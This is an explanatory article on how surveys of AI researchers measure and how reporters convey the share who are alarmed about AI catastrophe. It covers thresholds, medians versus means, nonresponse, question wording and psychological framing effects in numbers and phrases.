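# Conveying that a significant minority of experts is alarmed about AI catastrophe

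## What does it mean to say that a minority of experts is alarmed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is old, but it reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks underlies current systems. Others in the field think the fear is far-fetched or distracts from harms AI already causes. Anyone who tells the public where experts stand therefore has to describe a divided field.

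Here, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a vast scale, caused by AI. Survey researchers define it in their own ways and usually ask each respondent for a probability. The best-known example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), surveyed 2,778 people in 2023 who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each answer is one person's judgement expressed as a number. Nobody can check it against past cases, because there are none, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

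The estimates span nearly the whole scale. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined 1,321 answers to that question and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Calling a minority of experts "alarmed" means choosing a cutoff within this range and counting the people above it. That cutoff is chosen by whoever reports the result, not by the researchers who gave the estimates.

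### One set of answers, several true headlines

The number of experts who count as alarmed depends heavily on the probability used as the cutoff. Suppose that 100 researchers each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and 40 say 1 percent, 20 say 5 percent, 30 say 10 percent and 10 say 50 percent.

| Estimate | Researchers who gave this figure | Researchers who gave this figure or a higher one |
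|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

The right-hand column shows threshold shares, the fractions of respondents whose estimates are at or above a chosen level. A journalist with this table could accurately write that most researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance, or that one in ten see at least an even chance. These statements describe the same hundred people but would give readers very different pictures of the field.

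People also often summarize the whole group by its median or its mean. The median is the middle answer when the estimates are ordered from lowest to highest. Among the hundred researchers, the fiftieth and fifty-first both say 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the ordinary average, which here is (40 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100 = 9.4 percent, a figure nobody in the group gave. The ten people at 50 percent contribute more than half of the total. If they changed their answer to 90 percent, the mean would rise to 13.4 percent, but the median and the share at 10 percent or above would stay the same. A mean well above the median is therefore a sign that a small group gave very high estimates.

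The mean and the median are easy to confuse. A writer for IFLScience, a science news site, reported the survey's 5 percent as the "mean prediction", when it was the median and the mean, by Kauk's figures, was 16.2. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs these surveys, warns against a different misreading in its commentary *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). A median of 5 percent means that the middle researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, not that 5 percent of researchers expect one. In the invented group, nobody thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, yet the median is 5 percent.

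The difference between "at least" and "more than" also matters. People tend to give probabilities as round numbers, so many answers fall exactly on the thresholds reporters use. Forty of the hundred researchers gave *at least* 10 percent, but only ten gave *more than* 10 percent. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, "at least" in their abstract and "greater than" in the body, and a reader who took the second literally could reasonably assume that people who answered exactly 10 percent were not counted.

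Ten percent is a convenient convention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also used it, in a study of 272 experts who answered in several rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. The paper describes it as a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold". An expert's estimate is only a loose guide to how alarmed they feel. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 percent may be very alarmed, given what is at stake, while someone who puts it at 10 percent may still look forward to advanced AI because she expects enormous benefits if extinction is avoided. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones also gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones. So "alarmed" is best taken as shorthand for "gave an estimate at or above a stated level",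 with the level always named.

### Who answered, and what they were answering

The share of people who count as alarmed depends as much on who is asked as on the threshold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put nearly the same question to people arriving at Harvard in March 2026 for a talk on a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people tracked was in the 40 to 60 percent band, against 5 percent for the AI researchers. The Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend a talk with that title are already interested in the danger. Most of them were also not AI experts, and a reporter who left out both facts could have announced an alarmed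 majority.

The same thing can happen when the right people are invited but only some of them reply. If half of the forty researchers in our hundred who gave at least 10 percent reply, but only a quarter of the other sixty do, there will be 20 replies from the first group and 15 from the second. The share at or above 10 percent then rises from 40 to 57 percent. If the two reply rates are reversed, it falls to 25 percent. This is a reasonable concern about the survey by Grace and colleagues, since only about 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives reasons to think the distortion is small. For example, the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median as everyone else.

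Experts' estimates also depend on what the survey asks. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. Their panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. This is consistent with a median of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, because a loss of 100 billion dollars is a much smaller event than the end of human control, and we should expect experts to think it more likely.

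Questions about policy divide the field differently. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher can want a slowdown while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, or while worrying mostly about something else. So the researchers who put that chance above a given threshold may be a minority even if most of the field wants to slow down, and the meaning of "a minority of experts is alarmed" depends on which question the experts answered.

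Some critics go further and doubt that the answers to such questions mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not say how humanity would die out, what the imagined AI could do, or when it would exist. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. Van Erven's objection still has some force, because two people who both write "10 percent" may have different events in mind. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of a given answer reflects literal extinction and how much reflects some other kind of disempowerment. The survey still supports the rougher finding that many researchers see a real chance of something extremely bad.

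### Three ways of getting it wrong

People who misreport a spread like this tend to present the minority's view as a consensus, treat the majority's lower estimate as proof of safety, or describe two equal camps.

An expert consensus is agreement by a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is a significant threat that should be addressed. Part of its evidence is a survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Thirty-eight percent is a large minority, but not a consensus. The figure also measures how likely researchers think such an outcome is, not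 whether they think the threat should be addressed. Other evidence might support the assertion better, since 70 percent of respondents in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

A milder form of this mistake is to report the middle answer as if the group had agreed on it. Gizmodo's headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* suggests that scientists conferred and settled on a number. In the invented group, only twenty people out of a hundred said 5 percent. Kauk warns that AI systems may also convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. He put the survey question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the middle 90 percent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

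Broadcasters are most likely to go wrong by presenting two equal camps, because a debate needs two sides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom, which were gathered second-hand and rest on varying definitions of the term. They range from 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 percent, from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A debate between those two would leave out nearly everyone else. In the invented group, a panel with one researcher who said 50 percent and one who said 1 percent would show the audience one against one, when the real ratio is one to four, and would omit the fifty people who said 5 or 10 percent. Dividing the group at 10 percent, with forty on one side and sixty on the other, is also misleading, because a researcher at 5 percent is far closer to a colleague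 at 10 than that colleague is to someone at 50. Many individuals do not fit in either camp. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of their respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The majority's lower estimates don't prove that AI is safe, because people who give a low estimate still think catastrophe is possible, though unlikely. Someone who denied the risk would say that catastrophe could not happen, or that the whole idea is muddled. In the invented group, all sixty people below the 10 percent line gave 1 or 5 percent. An engineer who put the chance of a bridge collapsing at 1 percent would not be certifying the bridge. The lower figures are evidence that the danger is smaller than the alarmed minority believes, though how much they should count depends on how one combines many estimates into a single number.

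Survey design can blur the distinction between a low estimate and a dismissal. The lowest answer Kestin and Soares offered was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", so a person who thought the chance was 4 percent had to choose the same answer as a person who thought the idea absurd. Typed numbers are also ambiguous near zero. Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many answers of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent. If so, some people who answered 0 did not mean exactly zero, and some who answered 1 percent were close to dismissing the risk. LeCun's figure is above zero, but for most practical purposes he is dismissing the risk.

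AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an earlier round of the same survey, found that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 25 percent put the chance at zero. The remaining 27 percent gave a probability above zero but below 10 percent. A journalist who reports the 48 percent can accurately write that the rest "gave lower estimates", but "the rest see no danger" would be wrong about roughly half of them.

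## What share of AI researchers is alarmed, and why do surveys disagree?

Estimates of the share of AI researchers who are alarmed range from 3 percent to just over half. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The people surveyed probably did not differ much in their opinions, because every survey took place between 2022 and 2024 and sampled researchers who had recently published papers in AI or its subfields.

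### Four questions about the worst outcome

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They paid participants, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences and had 738 replies, a 17 percent response rate. The questions hardly change from round to round, according to AI Impacts' own account of its methods, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

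The surveyors asked every respondent to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10 percent |
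|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The phrase "between 38 and 51 percent" comes from these four results. At the 10 percent threshold, the alarmed are a minority on three of the questions and a bare majority on the fourth. At a 5 percent threshold, they are also a majority on the long-run question, where 58 percent gave the extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Seniority made little difference to the answers.

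The median in the last row is double the others, but the share of people who gave 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5 to 10 percent once that share reaches half.

The last row is also logically odd, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. It could also be a wording effect, because people often judge an event more likely when someone describes a specific way it could happen.

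AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that researchers were no less worried than before.

### Plausible, pessimistic, or a number

Other researchers have asked yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Of the 6,323 people in their target population, 327 took part, or about 5 percent. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64 percent disagreed.

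That is close to the 38 percent in the table, but the two figures measure different things. The language researchers were asked about a lower level of harm, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. But they were asked only about this century and only about harm caused by decisions made by AI systems, which might exclude a terrorist who used a chatbot to help design a virus. Most importantly, researchers may have understood "plausible" differently. One might use the word for a 3 percent chance, while another might reserve it for 20 percent. Some of the 64 percent who disagreed might have answered "5 percent" if they had taken the other survey.

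Surveys find less alarm when they ask vaguer questions about mood. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors about where "we will land with AI in the end". Fifteen percent were somewhat pessimistic, 2 percent were extremely pessimistic, and 72 percent were optimistic. A professor who thinks AI will probably turn out well, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone, could truthfully choose "somewhat optimistic". Grace and colleagues found many such people. Of their respondents, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

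In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful estimates from smaller groups by running a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. They recruited 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, 15 experts on existential risk in general, and 88 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent for the AI experts, 4.75 percent for the general existential-risk experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters.

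The AI experts' median of 3 percent is compatible with the 5 percent in the table. The tournament covered only extinction and only this century, and both limits should lower the estimate. The group was also so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for its median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent. The superforecasters' much lower figure matters more, because they had shown skill at prediction, though on questions that could be settled within months or years. The tournament result doesn't show what share of experts put the risk above a threshold such as 10 percent, since the median could be 3 percent whether many of them did or very few.

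### Asking for one greatest worry

The lowest figure comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to surveys that ask researchers for predictions. They wanted to know what was on researchers' minds, so they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors whose papers on AI had appeared in a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is broader than the one surveyed in 2023 because it includes scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were not paid. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team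 analysed 4,260 sets of answers, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

The team then read the 3,718 answers to the open question and sorted them into 51 categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Existential risk made up 3.4 percent, which later reports gave as "3 percent".

That category is narrower than worry about AI catastrophe. The team coded "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 percent, for answers about whether AI follows human values and stays under human direction. A further 1.0 percent fell under "disempowerment", which includes fear that humans will lose their agency as AI systems grow more capable. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of respondents, and probably fewer, because one answer could go into as many as three categories (the percentages for all categories add up to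 about 137). Some answers about alignment may also have concerned ordinary errors in important decisions. Roughly 3 to 8 percent, then, gave a worry related to catastrophe as their greatest one.

The team drew a stronger conclusion in public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But naming one greatest worry doesn't rule out having others. Comparison with the 2023 survey shows that the same method would make almost every concern about AI look rare. In that survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

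| Scenario | Deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern (2023) | Named as the one greatest worry (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| Catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals | more than 30% | 3.4% (existential risk) |

The categories match only roughly, and the two samples differ. Still, the low share for manipulation in the right-hand column doesn't mean that AI researchers are relaxed about it. The share for manipulation shrinks by a factor of about forty when people have to choose a single worry, and the share for false information shrinks by a factor of ten. The share for catastrophe also shrinks by a factor of about ten, or somewhat more if its 2023 share was well above 30 percent.

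### How the same people could give all three answers

Forty of the hundred imaginary researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If a surveyor asks them all whether a catastrophe is plausible, 30 or 50 percent might say yes, depending on how likely each researcher thinks an event must be to count as plausible.

Suppose instead that each of the hundred names a single greatest worry. Four of the forty might name human extinction, while the other thirty-six name fake videos, job losses or surveillance. Those answers would be consistent with giving extinction a 10 percent chance, because people often worry most about what they can see. Fake videos already exist, while extinction at those odds probably won't happen. If the two real surveys reached similar researchers, only about one in eleven of those who put the risk at 10 percent or above ranked existential risk first.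 The share rises to about one in five if alignment and disempowerment are counted as well.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Forty-four percent said "to a large extent" and another 11 percent "almost entirely". A majority of respondents also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so these answers don't necessarily mean that most researchers dismiss such fears. At least some seem to think that the danger is real and that people outside the field worry about it for the wrong reasons. The question did not specify which concerns or whose, so respondents may have had anything from robots in films to mass unemployment in mind.

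Someone choosing the top priority for a research programme may want to know what researchers worry about most. Someone asking whether a danger is serious enough to prepare for needs researchers' probability estimates, because a society can prepare for more than one danger at a time. The UCL figure therefore gives little reason to doubt that around four in ten researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, though it is strong evidence against the idea that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

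### Did the questions put doom in people's heads?

Critics of the 2023 survey say its wording produced the high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said the questions presuppose doom. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the surveyors treated researchers as having special insight into the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey series. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also fund a good deal of other work on AI risk.

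The long-run question did tell respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would exist. A researcher who sees a 50 percent chance that such machines will be built, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they are, puts the overall chance of disaster from that source at 5 percent, but her answer would have been recorded as 10. The three direct questions made no such assumption, yet they produced higher shares, between 41 and 51 percent. If the assumption inflated the answers, something else had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

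It is harder to rule out that mentioning extinction made it seem more likely. The long-run question asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five boxes, one of which listed extinction as an example, and people tend to put something in every box. The direct questions also named extinction. But a quarter of respondents in 2022 put zero in the box that mentioned it.

Wording did change these researchers' answers on other subjects. Grace and colleagues split respondents at random and asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached set levels, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the chance by set dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect outside the field. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million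 depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of familiar unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may protect them from swings that large, but they did not test this.

AI Impacts defends the survey partly by arguing that the result holds across wordings. Each respondent answered two versions of the question, and the four versions gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. This shows that small changes in wording matter little. But all four versions mention extinction, so the results can't show how researchers would answer if it were never mentioned.

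The surveyors also replied that the median was also 5 percent among people who had hardly thought about superhuman machines. This mainly addresses the concern about who took part, as does the finding that only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of such machines. That median does less to answer Dietterich, because everyone read the same questions. If the wording suggested the idea of doom, it would have suggested it to newcomers too, perhaps more easily. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which may mean that reflection raises concern or that concerned people reflect more.

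The UCL question avoids the problem because it suggests no particular danger, but it is limited by asking for only one worry. O'Donovan and colleagues, who also relied on a theory to interpret the answers, concluded that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Yet in the same survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI as broadly able as a human, is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Worry about existential risk or alignment was more common among those who thought it inevitable (5 percent) than among those who did not (1 percent). Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how capable AI will become.

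### What the people who did not reply could change

Most of the people these surveys contacted did not answer. If 15 percent respond, and 38 percent of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, those alarmed respondents make up about 6 percent of everyone contacted. When nothing is known about the nonrespondents, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of them are alarmed, to 91 percent, if all of them are.

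A twofold difference in reply rates, as in the invented group, would be a large but not absurd bias, and it is a more realistic test than either extreme. With 38 percent of respondents alarmed, the true share would be about 23 percent if alarmed researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, and about 55 percent, a majority, if they were half as likely.

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias. Most demographic groups replied at similar rates, and more than 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it. Their response rate was also normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get replies from about 10 percent. These checks make a twofold bias less likely but do not rule it out, because worried and unworried researchers could reply at different rates even if men and women, or junior and senior researchers, reply at similar ones. O'Donovan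 and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their survey too.

Differences in who replied cannot explain the gap between 38 percent and 3 percent. Alarmed researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with that of other researchers, would have to be about seventeen times higher in one survey than in the other. The surveys differed in their invitations, payment and timing, but nothing about those differences suggests an effect that large.

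### Average estimates from a panel

A newer study reports an average estimate rather than the share of experts who are alarmed. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates over repeated rounds. Organisers of such panels usually choose people for their knowledge rather than at random from a field. Members also influence one another by design, so the 272 final answers are not independent.

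For each of 24 risks, the panel gave probabilities for five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That average could come from a panel in which everyone said roughly one in five, or equally from one in which a fifth were certain and the rest saw no chance. The study's main results do not show which is the case, though the team has published its data. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) nevertheless reported in its headline that one in five *think* AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

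The panel answered under two assumptions about policy. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further steps against AI risks, it gave 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. A single "chance of doom" does not show how much such a forecast depends on what people do. Two experts who agree completely about the technology might give different numbers because one expects governments to act and the other does not.

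### Is wanting a slowdown still a minority view?

A minority of AI researchers favoured slowing AI development in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. By contrast, in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced systems.

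On that question, the worried were no longer a minority of those who answered. But the difference between the two figures may not measure how much opinion in the field changed, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was about hope and covered AI progress in general, with "much slower" as its most restrictive choice. The newer result concerns only the most advanced systems and includes people who want to stop developing them. Whether it holds for AI researchers as a whole depends on how the surveyors found their respondents and how many people declined to answer.

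Majority support for slowing down also does not mean that a majority gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance. Milder concerns already had majority support in 2023, when 54 percent of respondents rated a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as very important or among the most important in the field. The problem is that advanced AI would do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Even so, respondents did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

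## How do different words and numbers change what people hear?

A writer can report one survey result accurately in many ways. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that 36 percent of the language researchers surveyed considered an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible this century. A journalist could write that "one in three", "36 percent" or "more than a third" agreed, that "nearly two-thirds" did not, or that "some", "many" or "a significant minority" did. Psychologists have tested several of these kinds of wording and found that people respond to them differently. Most of the experiments were about diseases or minced beef, not expert opinion, so they can only suggest how readers would react to news about AI.

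### "One in three" and "36 percent"

"One in three" is 33.3 percent, so using it for 36 percent understates the figure by 2.7 percentage points. But people tend to judge a risk as larger when it is written as "1 in X".

Pighin, Savadori and colleagues described this tendency after seven experiments in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*. In the first, 63 women at an Italian maternity ward imagined they had booked a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and others that it was 5 in 1,000, which is the same risk. On a seven-point scale, the women who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who read "5 in 1,000". They also expected to worry more, at 5.2 compared with 4.2.

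The effect seems to depend on the numerator being 1. People gave similar ratings to "3 in 48" and "10 in 160". Another 87 adults read about the risk that a woman in Peru would suffer violence from her partner, and they rated "2 in 5" and "40 in 100" almost identically. That experiment is the closest to the survey result because its proportion is about the same size. It suggests that "36 in 100" and "9 in 25" would sound alike to most readers, while "one in three" might sound larger than either.

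Later studies confirmed the effect but found it smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the test five times and found no statistically significant difference in three of them. When they pooled their results with the original ones, covering 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, the "1 in X" groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

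Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, asked 975 adults to judge four travel risks. One was the chance of catching Lyme disease, which some people read as "1 in 3" and others as "13 in 39". Across the four risks, the "1 in X" form made the risk seem larger. The effect size was 0.63 when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but only 0.19 when they answered with a number. Those who gave numbers overestimated the risk by 6.0 percentage points after reading "1 in X" and by 3.5 points after reading the other form.

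The 2.5-point difference is close to the 2.7 points lost by rounding 36 percent down to one in three. A reader of "one in three" might therefore end up with about the same number in mind as a reader of "36 in 100", though perhaps with a stronger impression that the number is high. The comparison is rough because the experiments averaged over risks from 1 to 33 percent.

The format can also affect choices. In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich asked 1,912 British adults, across three experiments, whether they would cancel a trip because of malaria or refuse a steroid because of its side effects. The odds of making the cautious choice were about 1.3 times as high when the risk appeared as "1 in X" as when it appeared as an equivalent ratio with larger numbers. One pair of figures came from real medical information. Britain's National Health Service gave the risk of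 certain side effects as 1 in 20 on its website, while the drug's leaflet gave it as 5 in 100.

Older research seems to show the opposite effect. Many people prefer a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10, as if they noticed the number of winning tickets and neglected the total. Psychologists call this ratio bias. Pighin and colleagues point out that such studies usually showed people both versions at once, whereas a patient usually hears only one. Someone who sees a single headline also gets only one version, so the "1 in X" effect is probably the better guide to how that person will react. Ratio bias matters more for someone comparing two figures, who might find "360 in 1,000" more impressive than "36 in 100".

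In the "1 in X" experiments, the number was the chance of an event, such as catching malaria, whereas "one in three researchers agree" gives the share of people who hold an opinion. Readers might picture three scientists, one of them worried, which could make the worry more vivid, but these experiments did not test that.

### "Agree" and "do not agree"

A reporter can describe the same result by the 36 percent who agreed or the 64 percent who disagreed. In the 1980s, Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* reported that people judged ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank once they had tasted the beef, probably because they then had evidence of their own. Few members of the public have comparable evidence about the danger of AI, so the choice between "agree" and "disagree"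 may affect them more than it affects AI researchers.

Small words can have a similar effect. The psychologists Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford gave people sentences containing "few" or "a few" and asked them to write the next sentence. People who read that *a few* fans went to a match mostly wrote about those fans, but people who read that *few* fans went often wrote about the fans who stayed away, and why. So "a few researchers expect a catastrophe" may lead readers to wonder what worries those researchers, while "few researchers expect a catastrophe" may lead them to wonder why the rest are calm.

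"Just" and "only" probably work the same way as "few". Improve the News, a site that sets opposing commentaries side by side, summarised one side's case by saying that "just 41%" of researchers wanted AI regulated. In the next sentence, it said that if "one-third" were warning of a major catastrophe, it was time to pause. The passage presented 41 percent as disappointingly low and 33 percent as alarmingly high.

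Reacting to such wording can be rational. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a cup that contained half the water it could hold. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full, and "half full" if it had started empty. Listeners could therefore infer from the description how the cup had probably started. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, apply the same reasoning to medicine, where people rate a treatment more highly if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a doctor who chooses to mention the survivors may be hinting that the treatment saves more people than usual, so the choice of words can give listeners real information.

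In their survey of language researchers, Michael and colleagues described the same percentage in two ways. They called the 36 percent who found an AI catastrophe plausible "a substantial minority", but reported that "only 36%" agreed that tests made only of text can measure how well a computer understands language. Respondents had also predicted one another's answers, and their average prediction for the statement about text was 47 percent, so "only" meant that agreement was lower than the field had expected. The researchers judged the catastrophe figure by a different standard, saying that the stakes were extremely high.

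Wording can hint that a number is surprisingly high or low, but the hint is useful only if the writer chose the wording for a relevant reason. An editor may prefer "one in three fear disaster" because more people will click on it, and a company may prefer "nearly two-thirds disagree" because it wants to sell AI. Readers who take the hint in these cases mistake a sign of the writer's motives for evidence about the researchers.

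Saying that 64 percent of respondents "do not agree" also has a factual problem. Michael and colleagues calculated their percentages without the people who called a question ill-posed, said they knew too little, or preferred not to answer. These people made up less than 20 percent of respondents on every question and less than 10 percent on most. If 10 percent had declined to take a side on the catastrophe question, about 32 percent of all respondents would have agreed and about 58 percent would have disagreed, so it would be wrong to say that "more than a third" of respondents agreed. The safest wording is "36 percent of those who took a side".

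"Agree" and "disagree" also make the two sides sound firmer than they are. The survey had no neutral answer, and respondents with even a slight leaning were instructed to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree". Both the 36 percent and the 64 percent therefore include people who were nearly undecided.

### "Some", "many" and "a significant minority"

When a report uses words without numbers, readers supply their own figure. "Some researchers agree" is true whether 3 percent agree or 90 percent do, though most readers would take it to mean fewer than half. Moxey and Sanford found that the proportion people infer from such words depends partly on what they expected beforehand. Someone who thinks of AI risk as science fiction and someone who has read widely about it may therefore take "many researchers are worried" to mean quite different proportions.

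"Many" is also ambiguous because it can describe either a headcount or a proportion. In the language survey, at most about 118 people (36 percent of 327) agreed that an AI catastrophe was plausible. In the 2024 survey by University College London, about 126 people (3.4 percent of 3,718) named existential risk as their greatest worry. By headcount, "many researchers" fits both results equally well, although the first share is about ten times the second.

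Readers can tell from "a significant minority" that the group is smaller than half, but the writer decides how small a group can be and still count as significant. The Jerusalem Post used the phrase for the 36 percent and gave the number a few lines later. Michael and colleagues used "substantial minority" both for the 36 percent and for the 30 percent who expected funding and jobs in their field to collapse within ten years, and they called 17 percent "a small minority". Their boundary must lie between 17 and 30 percent, but another writer could put it at 10 or 35. In statistics, "significant" describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce, and some readers may think the writer means that.

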